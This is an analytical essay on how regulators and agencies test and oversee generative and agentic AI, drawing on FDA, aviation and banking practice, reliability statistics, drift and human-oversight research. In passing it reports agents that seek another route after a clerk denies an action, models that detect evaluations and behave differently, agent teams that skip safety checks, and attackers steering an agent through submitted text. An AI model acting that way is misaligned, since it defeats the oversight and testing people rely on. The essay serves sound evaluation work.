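The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee devoted its first meeting, in November 2024, to generative AI, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting* (2024). In the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), agency staff said the difficulty is that the devices' outputs are variable and "potentially unbounded". They also said the devices often rely on a foundation model, a general model that may change rapidly and may not itself be a medical device.

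Much of the committee's advice extends ordinary testing. It said manufacturers should describe specific use cases, say whether a person is in the loop, and report how repeatable the outputs are, how often they are fabricated and how serious the errors are. The committee also wanted the original application to include a plan for monitoring the device in use, especially where little is known about the foundation model. It discussed an interim deployment before wide use and regarded change control plans as a useful basis for monitoring at several sites.

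The advice is weakest on models that a manufacturer did not train itself. The committee recommended comparing local data with the training data to detect drift, which is sensible for a company that trained its own model but usually impossible for one building on another company's. The committee acknowledged that the information may be missing and said manufacturers should then reduce the uncertainty, but it did not settle on a method. It called for new tools and frameworks, and probably could not have done more in two days.

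Since then, the FDA has finalised its guidance on change control plans but not its broader guidance on managing AI-enabled software over a device's life, which *Beyond Component Testing* still lists as a draft in 2026. The maker of a generative device can also propose a plan, but it would have to consist of specific changes that the company can test. A supplier's future release of a better model is neither specific nor under the company's control. The FDA's examples of plans involve alarms, ventilator settings and medical images, where it is fairly clear what a correct output is.

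### Frozen models in aircraft

Aviation authorities distinguish AI that learns only before use from AI that keeps learning during use. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) calls the first "learned" AI and the second "learning" AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made a similar distinction in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which covers offline learning, where the developer freezes the model before approval, but not online learning, where the model would keep adjusting in flight.

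A developer can still improve a frozen model by collecting data from flights, retraining the model on the ground and submitting the result as a new version. The regulator then assesses a series of fixed systems, each with its own evidence.

That evidence is hard to produce even for a frozen model. In conventional aviation software, engineers write down what the software must do, trace the code back to those requirements and test it against them. The amount of work depends on how bad a failure would be. A neural network doesn't fit this method well, because its behaviour comes from data and no particular weight corresponds to a requirement. EASA addresses this with learning assurance, which is systematic work to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model will perform well enough on data it has not seen.

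A camera system that finds the runway during landing illustrates the steps. The developer first defines the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as daylight, a certain range of visibility and particular kinds of runway. The developer must then show that its data cover those conditions, including the rarer combinations, and keep the test images separate from the training images. After training, it checks how well the model performs on new images and whether small disturbances, such as glare, change its output. Finally, it checks that the model behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer, since engineers may have compressed it to fit.

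The same idea exists for road vehicles. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, describe an automotive standard, ISO 21448, that emphasises defining the operational design domain, detecting when a system has left it and switching to a safe fallback. They want agents to have an assurance framework comparable to the graded certification of aviation and car safety, but this is a research agenda. Across the fields they survey, they list the lack of safety guarantees under changed or hostile conditions as one of the recurring gaps.

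Even an open-ended language model that is frozen, like a runway detector, can be very hard to specify this way. A tester can sample from "visibility between two and ten kilometres", but "letters from people claiming benefits" is hardly a range, since a claimant may write about a divorce, quote a tribunal or enclose a threat. The output is no easier to specify, because an engineer can measure how far the detected runway is from the real one but has no single correct letter to compare a draft with.

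For agents, *Beyond Component Testing* describes this as a specification mismatch. Classical tests need requirements that testers can state as properties of inputs and outputs, but goals like "escalate appropriately" are incomplete, depend on context and extend over time. Suppose version C, the claims agent, asks a claimant for a missing payslip and hears nothing for three weeks. Whether it should remind the claimant, close the claim or alert a clerk depends on what happened earlier and perhaps on whether the claimant is in hospital. The paper recommends testing whole sequences of actions in realistic scenarios and setting explicit limits on what an agent may do by itself.

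Memory makes it harder to classify AI as learned or learning, much as it complicates the EU's test for a substantial modification. If version C keeps notes from one claim and uses them on the next, its model is "learned" in the American sense, but the system as a whole may be "learning".

### Model validation in banks

Banks use models to set credit limits, price loans and estimate losses, and a model can become inaccurate when the economy changes, even if no one alters it. The American approach, model risk management, has therefore never relied on a single check before use. The latest revision is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other banking agencies on 17 April 2026. It replaces the framework that had governed bank practice since 2011, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

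Validation means finding out whether a model performs as expected and where its limits are. Banks normally validate a model before first using it, although a bank with an urgent need may use it sooner under tighter controls. One part of validation examines conceptual soundness, which means whether the design, assumptions and choice of data make sense. Where the theory is hard to inspect, the bank can compare the model with others or use methods that show which inputs drive its results.

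The other main part, outcomes analysis, compares the model's outputs with what happened. Suppose a model predicts that 300 of 10,000 borrowers will default, and 420 do. If defaults were independent, chance alone would typically move the number by about 17 either way, so an excess of 120 needs an explanation. Either the model is wrong or conditions have changed since the bank built it. The bank then has to decide whether to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. It also uses ongoing monitoring to check for the same problem when products, customers or markets change.

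The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get something changed. It covers models from outside suppliers too. A bank may never see a supplier's code or data, but it should still understand the model's design and check its results in use. The agencies also want banks to consider risk across all their models together, because several may share the same data or assumptions and fail at the same time. The same concern would apply to an organisation with ten systems built on one language model.

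The bank guidance, however, excludes generative and agentic AI. The agencies explain briefly in a footnote that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models. The agencies do not argue that validating a language model is impossible or unnecessary. They say a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the right controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover.

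The definition of a model refers to methods that turn data into quantitative estimates, so it might have excluded many uses of language models, such as drafting letters, even without the footnote. But the footnote also excludes a language model that reads a loan application and estimates the risk of default, which is the kind of output the definition describes. The guidance could therefore cover a bank's simple statistical model but not a much less transparent language model that does the same job.

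Excluding generative AI from the guidance makes less practical difference than it sounds, because the guidance is only a set of recommendations. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the accompanying bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, states that supervisors will not criticize banks merely for not following the guidance. The guidance is also aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

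Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that examiners ask banks about suppliers, human oversight and "kill switches". One of them said that AI now comes up in every examination. These accounts come from only a few people, and the OCC and the Federal Reserve did not confirm them. In April the agencies also announced a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, which would gather views before any decision on new guidance.

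Banks have to work out the details themselves, a complaint made in *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker. According to an OCC report quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), banks "may consider expanding" their use of generative and agentic AI for material financial decisions. But the same report warns about still-developing validation methods and a lack of explainability. If banks do expand that use, the gap in the guidance will affect more of their important decisions.

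### What a general agency could borrow

The change control plan mainly addresses one of the five assumptions, that the version is fixed. It allows the system to change, but only in specified ways, and each change must pass a specified test. The purpose stays fixed, and responsibility rests with a manufacturer that controls the updates. Output must still be bounded, because otherwise it is hard to write a test that a future version must pass.

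An agency could adopt the plan almost unchanged for version A, the claim classifier. The agency knows that the claim form will change, so it can describe in advance how it will retrain the classifier and what score the new release must reach.

Version B needs more preparation. The agency could keep 1,000 past claims and run them through the old and new models whenever the provider announces a replacement. Staff would check each letter for the benefit rate, the deadline and the paragraph on appeal rights, and the agency would switch only if the new model did about as well as the one the officer first approved. The same test could cover edits to the prompt, and would catch the 150-word limit that made the appeal paragraph disappear.

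This works only if the provider gives notice and keeps the old model available while the agency tests. The FDA has legal powers to use when a manufacturer departs from a plan, but an agency has only the rights in its contract. The agency also needs someone who can judge whether the test is sound. The monitor's manufacturer happened to notice a new ability, but a test of three facts in a letter won't reveal one that nobody thought to look for.

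Freezing a system prevents version changes and makes the evidence easier to interpret. An agency can sometimes do this by contracting for a dated release or by running an openly available model on its own machines. It then has to decide how to handle security fixes and providers that retire old releases. It also can't freeze everything, because benefit rates change, and a version B without the new rates would consistently give wrong answers.

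An agency that didn't train the model can do little of the rest of learning assurance, but the operational design domain is worth borrowing. The agency could limit version B to housing claims in English with no more than five pages of attachments, and send everything else to a clerk. Narrowing the inputs would make a sample of test letters more informative, though it wouldn't firmly limit the outputs. It would also give version C a clearer purpose, provided something other than the agent decides which claims qualify.

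Excluding generative AI from the guidance addresses none of the five assumptions. It has some merit, because putting a language model through a validation method that doesn't fit could produce a reassuring document with little evidence behind it. A bank whose generative AI falls outside the guidance still faces examiners who can ask what that AI does. Most general agencies have no such examiner, so leaving generative AI out of their framework would mean checking version A and letting version C into use unchecked. The bank practices that the exclusion withholds from generative AI, especially effective challenge and the comparison of outputs with outcomes, are more useful to an agency than the exclusion itself. For version C, staff could review a sample of closed claims each month and count how many they would have decided differently.

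These regimes help least with AI that acts independently. The FDA has an example of software that acts, an ultrasound aid that adjusts imaging settings while a clinician scans. But it adjusts a known set of parameters, the clinician is holding the probe, and a bad setting produces a poor image that someone can retake. An agent that stops a benefit payment on a Friday evening can cut someone's income before anyone checks the record.

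## Why passing a test once does not settle how the system will behave

Suppose the benefits agency tries version C, the claims agent, on 300 claims and staff find no mistakes. An agent that gets one claim in 100 wrong would still have about a 5% chance of that clean record, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. By the usual statistical convention, staff therefore can't rule out an error rate of up to 1%. In general, after n independent trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.)

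The true error rate may be much lower than this bound. But if the agency handles 40,000 claims a year, a 1% error rate would mean 400 claims handled wrongly, and 300 trials without an error don't rule that out. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without an error. A single error in the 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The rule also requires that the 300 claims are a random draw from those the agent will meet, that the agent stays the same afterwards, and that somebody can recognise every mistake. The trials must also be independent, which they easily fail to be if testers run a few claims many times. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) illustrates this with 20 simulated tasks, each attempted 20 times. Treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the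 average success rate, but accounting for there being only 20 tasks gives 7.3 points. If the agency's 300 trials were really 15 claims run 20 times each, a clean record would still be compatible with an agent that always mishandles 18% of claims, because 15 random claims could all miss that group.

### Twelve steps per claim

Suppose version C takes 12 steps per claim, from opening the file to updating the record, and gets each step right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent and nothing corrects errors, it would complete 0.99¹², or about 88.6%, of claims without an error. Of 40,000 claims, roughly 4,500 would contain at least one error.

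This result assumes that errors are independent, which puts it close to the worst case of 4,800 flawed claims, where no claim has more than one error. Errors may well cluster, for instance because an illegible scan causes trouble at several steps. If they all fell on the same 1% of claims, only 400 would be flawed.

The assumption of no recovery is also pessimistic. Agents often retry a failed search, and ordinary software can reject an impossible date. If such checks repaired half of the errors at each step, about 2,300 claims would be flawed. However, Al-Refai and colleagues point out that errors can accumulate as an agent works and that some actions are irreversible. If step 2 misreads the date on which someone lost a job, step 7 can calculate perfectly and still arrive at the wrong amount. The claim was already flawed, so the count stays the same, but the flaw becomes more serious. Other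 flaws hardly matter, such as a note filed under the wrong heading, so not all of the 4,500 flawed claims would lead to wrong payments.

For 99% of claims to finish without an error, each of the 12 steps would have to be about 99.92% reliable, or roughly one error in 1,200. By the 3/n rule, showing that level of reliability for a single step takes around 3,600 error-free trials. Running 300 whole claims from start to finish and checking the results takes much less work.

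### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers who run an agent repeatedly on the same task measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt, its pass@8 is practically 100%, while its pass^8 is 43%.

Pass@k suits a programmer who can ask for eight versions of a function, run them all and keep one that works. The benefits agency can't do that with version C, because every run may change a record or send a letter. It also has to treat people in the same circumstances alike, so an agent that approves one and refuses another has failed even if its average score is good. Pass^k is therefore the better measure for the agency.

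The average success rate is not enough to calculate pass^k, the share of tasks a system passes on all k runs. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) gives a formula for independent runs, the single-run rate raised to the power k, but warns that real runs often deviate from it. The formula can also be far off when applied to an average over many tasks. According to *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 60% of the customer-service tasks in the τ-bench benchmark on a single run in 2024, and 25% on all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 1.7%. The model must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally.

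A larger experiment from 2026 comes close to the work of version C. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built 507 business tasks, including insurance claims, refunds, booking changes and requests for staff access to software. In each one, an agent talks to a simulated user, follows a written policy and changes records through tools. The grading software then compares the final database with the correct one, so the agent may take any route but fails if it leaves out a change or makes an extra one. Each of 18 models attempted every task 20 times. The results for four of them were:

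| Model | Average success on one attempt | Tasks solved all 20 times | Tasks solved only sometimes | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

An officer who saw only the first column would treat Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 as equals, although Opus 5 succeeded on every attempt at almost twice as many tasks. GPT-6 Astra has a lower average than GPT-5.4 but may be easier to approve, because an agency could find out which kinds of task it always fails and send those to clerks. That is hardly possible with Kimi-K3, which could either succeed or fail on four out of five tasks.

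The failures are also hard to see. Li and colleagues examined nearly 80,000 failed attempts across 12 of the models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed a record and then closed the conversation normally. In 43%, the database contained something that should not have been there. Staff who tested version C by reading its closing messages would pass most of these attempts.

The percentages are specific to this benchmark. Its records are synthetic, and its simulated user always cooperates, never misremembers a fact and never changes its goal. In an audit, two AI judges flagged about 6% of the simulated user's follow-up messages as containing unsupported or contradictory claims, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked. The simulated user may therefore have caused some of the failures, and real claimants would probably cause others that did not appear in the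 test.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at reliability more broadly. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing, handling files and reasoning in several steps. They cut τ-bench down to 26 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answers in the key, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. An agency that writes its own test claims should expect to make some of the same mistakes. They turned off the random choice of words wherever a model allowed it, but the results still varied from run to run because of factors such as hardware rounding and the load on the provider's servers. So an agency can't make version C fully repeatable by changing that setting.

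Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions in five ways and deliberately made tools fail. Most models coped well with the broken tools, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was worded differently. This is a serious weakness for a service that receives letters from the public. They conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability.

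That conclusion may already be slightly too pessimistic. In the data from Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 70 tasks in all 20 attempts, and Claude Opus 5 solved 241. Most of that gain came from better accuracy, since the number of tasks with mixed results fell only from 215 to 160. However, GPT-6 Astra was much more consistent than GPT-5.4, with mixed results on 129 tasks compared with 334. Five runs on 26 tasks are also a small basis for a general trend.

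An agent can use the same tools in two runs but give them different values. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, repeated identical requests and scored the similarity of the runs from 0 to 1. The choice and order of tools scored 0.87, but the values passed to those tools scored only 0.69. (Rabanser and colleagues found the order of actions less stable than this, so its stability probably depends on the task.) Version C, for example, could call the right tool to set a payment in both runs but enter a different start date in each, and a log that lists only the tools used would not show the difference.

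### When the model changes

The same version of a model can give different results on the same test, so a difference between two test results doesn't prove that the provider has changed anything. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, suggests borrowing a practice from laboratory measurement, in which testers compare two samples from the same version before they compare different versions. The difference between those two samples should be zero, so any difference testers find shows how much of any later "drift" could be noise.

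Researchers have reported drift for years. In a well-known early comparison, which Kaplan recounts, the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed widely on several tasks. Those models are obsolete, but the problem persists. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. When they repeated a test two months later under the same model name, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. The name ended in "latest", and a provider can point such a name at a new version at any time.

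One result suggests that contracting for a dated release may not always prevent changes in behaviour. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes the same experiment run on a dated GPT-4o release eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June. The effect under study was strong in May and exactly zero in all eight June runs. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update, which is possible, but nobody outside the provider can confirm it. The zeros could also come from a fault in the test software, although the paper reports checking the protocol and the model's name.

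*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) gives a weaker example of the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the one it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. The paper suggests that a silent change in the provider's infrastructure may be the cause, but with only one attempt per day, ordinary variation in the model's output explains the failure just as well. Comparing repeated runs of the same model version would help distinguish the two explanations.

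The same small, manual test is more convincing about openly announced versions. Where an older Claude model had filled in a form despite missing data, some newer ones returned an empty result for security reasons. One model answered in the wrong programming language, and others added explanations when they should have returned only code. Several of these changes are defensible, and the more cautious empty results may be improvements. But if version B, the letter-drafting system, passes its output to software that expects a particular format, such an improvement can stop the letters from going out.

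An agency can also cause drift by changing a setting. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then measured whether they had become more self-interested or more willing to help with harmful requests. One of the models can reason step by step before answering. With reasoning on, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice until more than three-quarters of the training material was harmful, but with reasoning off, it got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan damaged these small models on purpose, so we can infer little about a commercial product from the size of the effect. Still, agencies do shorten or turn off reasoning to save time and money, and a test run with reasoning on doesn't show how the system will behave with it off.

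An agency can't stay on one version indefinitely either. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for businesses, providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release. An agency that takes nine months to approve version C could use it for as little as three months before needing evidence for a successor.

### Inputs from people who want the agent to fail

The tests described so far mostly use ordinary inputs. The simulated user in the experiment by Li and colleagues plays someone who wants the agent to succeed, and Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left out adversarial attacks. But Version C reads whatever the public sends, which may include text written to steer the agent.

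An error rate from a random sample of claims doesn't apply to inputs an attacker chooses deliberately. The agency needs the agent to work correctly every time (pass^k), while an attacker needs only one success (pass@k). If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and nobody stops the attacker after the first failures, the probability that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is about 95%. Even if all 300 of the agency's trials had been attacks and all had failed, the agency couldn't rule out a success rate high enough for a patient attacker to almost certainly get through.

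Some τ-bench results are relevant to milder pressure. An AI judge checked the agents' conversations for several kinds of violation, including giving in to emotional appeals, accepting unverified claims of authority and skipping identity checks. The most recent models committed markedly fewer violations than older ones, and severe violations were rare. The most common problem was a wrong charge or refund, which can happen without a hostile user. These results are encouraging for a service that deals with upset or pushy people, but they don't measure how version C would cope with someone who studies its replies and tries again.

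### Approved parts and teams of agents

Agencies like to reuse approvals. If the security team has already approved a language model, a document reader and a payment tool, starting again when someone connects them seems wasteful. Classical software testing partly supports reuse, because engineers test each component and then a limited set of connections between them.

*Beyond Component Testing* calls the problem with this approach a decomposition mismatch. An agent's failures often arise from the way its model, memory, tools and users interact, so evidence about each part doesn't carry over to the whole. Suppose the document reader correctly extracts "03/04", meaning 3 April, from a British letter, and the payment tool correctly accepts dates in the American order. The claimant's benefit then starts on 4 March, even though both parts passed their tests. In the Canadian ticketing example,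 the agent that began closing cases and the ticketing system were also both doing what their owners had set them up to do.

A system that looks like a single model may also have several hidden parts. *AI Assurance* describes business applications in which one question from a user passes through a safety check, a classifier, a rewriting step, the main answer and a formatting step. Each step is a separate call to a language model, so a change to the model can affect all five.

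The clearest experimental evidence comes from systems whose components are whole agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of one project manager and eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model. The researchers repeated the experiment with five Claude models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times.

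In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The researchers set these targets so that no program could meet both, then measured which one the programs missed. With three of the models, the teams' programs caught far fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 35 percentage points for Opus 4.6, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 59 for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. For the other two, it was between one and five points.

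That order partly reversed on a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a model's strength nor its result on one task predicted how a team of its copies would do on another. An agency that has approved a model as a single agent therefore can't assume that a group of its copies will behave the same way.

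Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave problems to others. Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely than the single agent to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix it once they had noticed. Averaged over the models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team, but the difference fell to about 4 points after the researchers controlled for those three behaviours. On the news task, the connection was much weaker and appeared consistently with only one model. Another Claude model had coded the behaviours from the agents' logs. It had to quote evidence for every finding, but it also had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its coding.

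The researchers tried a group chat, a reviewer for each programmer, programmers who reviewed one another, and reviewers told to look for safety problems in the whole system, but none of these reliably helped. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished product, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. This brought the teams back to the level of a single agent on the sepsis task, but on the news task, teams of Opus 4.6 still fell 8 points short.

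The study covers only Claude models, and some of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Its tasks also force a choice between safety and cost that an ordinary claim may not involve. Even so, version C could be a team in which one agent reads the documents, another checks eligibility and a third updates the record. Each could do its part acceptably while none of them checks whether the claimant is paid the right amount.

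### How much better testing can repair

Much of this seems to support better testing, and Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeated runs, varied conditions and regular re-evaluation. The UK's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* likewise tells government teams to test in conditions that reflect real use and to retest whenever the model, data or surrounding software changes. An agency that did all this would learn far more than it could from a single test, but each of these measures would still miss something.

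Better sampling does the most to improve the estimate of the error rate on ordinary claims. Suppose testers have time for 2,000 runs, and the agent's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across claims, as in the simulation by Milletarì and Kundu. If they run 100 claims 20 times each, the standard error of the average success rate is about 3 percentage points. If they run 2,000 different claims once each, it is 1.1 points. But single runs don't show whether the agent would get the same result on the same claim again, so a sensible plan is to run most claims once and a smaller group many times.

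Repeating a test does not correct for a sample with the wrong mix of claims, as Milletarì and Kundu also stress. If last year's claims include few from people leaving prison, and a new scheme brings in hundreds, the old sample is out of date. Even a representative sample can miss rare cases. A situation that occurs in one claim out of 5,000 has only a 6% chance of appearing among 300. Testers can and should write such cases themselves, but a set of deliberately difficult claims does not measure the error rate for ordinary ones.

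**Realistic test environments** address a different weakness, which is that a model may behave differently in testing than in use. Kirgis and colleagues compared ChatGPT in the chat window with the same model reached through the programming interface that researchers normally use. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface, and it referred people to outside help 40 times as often in the chat window. For ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller and went the other way. The study covered 56 conversations on a subject far from benefit claims, and its human graders agreed only moderately. But the differences are large enough to matter to an agency whose technical staff test a model through one route while its clerks use another. Testing the assembled system, with a copy of the real records and the real tools, avoids that mistake and would also catch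 the swapped date.

A test copy of a service leaves out any claimant behaviour that nobody thought to include, such as getting angry, forgetting to reply for three weeks, or sending the same form twice because the first letter frightened them. Models can also often detect that they are being evaluated, according to research that Kaplan reviews. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use, and repeating the same recognisable test does not strengthen it.

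A limited trial on live claims, with a clerk checking each result, avoids most of these problems. It probably provides the best evidence an agency can collect, provided the clerk catches the errors. But at 20 claims a day, checking 3,000 takes 150 working days, and by then the provider may have released another model.

**Retesting** is the only one of the three that addresses a changing version. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends running every update on two sets of cases. One set stays the same, like the 1,000 past claims the agency could keep for version B, and the other is fresh, so that testers notice when the work itself has changed. The framework also proposes counting how often the new version chooses a different kind of outcome, such as refusing a request that the old one would have answered. Staff can then read those cases, since a high count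 doesn't by itself mean the update is bad. The count doesn't include changes within the same kind of outcome, so staff would still have to check the content of version B's letters.

As with the intensive care alarm, the number of cases matters. If an update doubled version C's error rate from 2% to 4%, staff would expect about four mistakes in 200 claims before the update and eight after it, a difference that often arises by chance. In 1,000 claims they would expect 20 and 40, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Someone has to check each result, so cost limits how often an agency can run such a test.

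Changes between tests remain a problem, as they were with yearly reviews. Even with monthly retests, version C could process around 3,300 claims on a changed model before anyone checked it. Staff can then use the retest to identify which month's claims to reopen, but it won't have protected the people who made them. There is also little research on this problem. Of the 262 papers that *Beyond Component Testing* surveys, 105 are mainly about how agents behave in evaluations, and only 14 are mainly about whether evidence stays valid over time.

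None of these experiments measured the error rate of a particular agency's system. Li and colleagues tested general-purpose agents on invented companies' policies, with 20 attempts at made-up tasks. Version C might do much better, because it handles one kind of claim and the agency can refine its instructions for months. It might also do worse, because a benefits agency's records contain decades of inconsistent entries and its rules have exceptions that nobody wrote down. An agency can't tell which from laboratory results, but they can help it decide what to ask a supplier, such as what share of test claims the agent gets right on every attempt, and whether someone compared the final records with the correct ones or only read the agent's report.

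Very rare, very serious errors are the hardest to test for. To be confident that version C wrongly stops someone's benefit in fewer than one claim in 100,000, the agency would need, by the 3/n rule, about 300,000 trials without that error on an unchanged system. That is more than seven years of claims. No test before approval can provide that many trials, which is one reason to limit what an agent can do rather than rely on predicting its behaviour.

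## Whether human reviewers can supply the oversight that frameworks rely on

A clerk reads version B's letters before they go out, and the agency could have another clerk approve every change that version C makes to a record. Under the 2022 New South Wales framework, the agency could use that approval to argue that its agent is only a midrange risk. The Australian Government's 2026 addendum to the federal AI technical standard requires agencies that use agents to keep a human in the loop or on the loop. Such rules protect claimants only if the clerk notices a wrong letter or update and stops it. Researchers have studied that ability for decades, with mostly discouraging results.

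### What a reviewer needs

A clerk who approves each action needs time and the right information. A prompt that shows only a line of code does not help a clerk who needs to know that a payment will stop on Friday. The clerk must also know the benefit rules well enough to recognise a mistake, and must be free to refuse, which is hard if a manager counts closed claims. A refusal must also stop the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that agents are designed to look for another route after someone denies a request. If the clerk refuses a payment change, Version C might try to make it with a different tool.

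A clerk on the loop needs all of this and also a chance to act before the harm, because the agent acts without waiting for approval. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes how a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes when it alerted its operator to take over, 0.2 seconds before the collision. The operator had had time to become complacent and stop supervising, and the alert came too late for them to retake control.

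Version C could likewise change a payment and send the letter about it before a clerk watching it could intervene. The agency could hold payment changes for a few hours to give the clerk time, but this would slow the service. Gardhouse and colleagues note that oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the reason for using an agent, which is that it works by itself. They also doubt that stop switches and rollbacks will always work, since some actions are irreversible.

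*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the usual models of human oversight assume the system is a classifier whose output goes to a person. That describes version A well, but with version C the clerk may be asked to approve step 9 of 12 without having seen the first eight.

### Automation bias in public decisions

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check its work less carefully. It can lead people to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or to do nothing because the system gave no warning. A clerk might approve a letter with last year's benefit rate, or overlook an incomplete claim because the system didn't flag it.

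*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policy texts. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 require that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that the first kind is easy to satisfy by having an official rubber-stamp the algorithm's output, and that the other two expect more of people than the evidence supports.

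Some of that evidence, from police and courts, shows that people are bad at telling when to trust an algorithm. Police in London thought a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrule algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk, but they typically make the decision worse, by detaining people the algorithm recommended for release. Green cites one exception, an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

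Green's second objection is that requiring human oversight makes a poor system look acceptable. An agency can then adopt a tool that nobody would trust on its own, and the reviewer may be blamed for the tool's faults. Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies justify its use in writing, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval. Public approval seems excessive for a tool that drafts letters, but it is reasonable to ask for evidence that reviewers are effective, especially where having them lowers the system's risk rating.

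Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which a reviewer can't look up. A benefit rate in a letter is easier to check, so a more recent experiment is closer to version B. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 multiple-choice questions about food benefits. The 31 in the control group worked unaided and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%.

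The chatbots' suggestions helped overall. Caseworkers with the best chatbots, which were at least 96% accurate, got 76% of the questions right. But caseworkers were poor at spotting the chatbots' mistakes. On questions where some participants saw a wrong suggestion, unaided caseworkers got 38% right, and a wrong suggestion lowered that by 18 percentage points. On easy questions, which about three-quarters of unaided caseworkers answered correctly, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by roughly two-thirds, so it misled caseworkers who would probably have known the answer on their own.

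Caseworkers' opinions of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy. They also rejected good advice, answering only 65% of the hard questions correctly even when the chatbot was always right. A tool like this can improve the service even when the caseworkers reviewing its answers are a weak safeguard.

The experiment may understate what a clerk can do. Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to look anything up, and chose difficult questions, only about half of which resembled the caseworkers' daily work. A clerk with the rate table open should do better, if there is time to use it. *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of the UK public sector, reports a case in which review worked. A social worker used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, read the summary and found that it had "called out something completely different". The interviewee who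 described the case said the client might otherwise have received the wrong care plan.

Few of the public servants Snow interviewed for *From satisficing to artificing* said they deferred to algorithmic tools. Most said they combined the tools with their own judgement, and some avoided them. This counters the picture of officials who approve everything, but interviews can't detect deference that people don't notice in themselves. In the first round of *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, the 12 participants could describe lapses in their oversight but might not recognise them as they happened.

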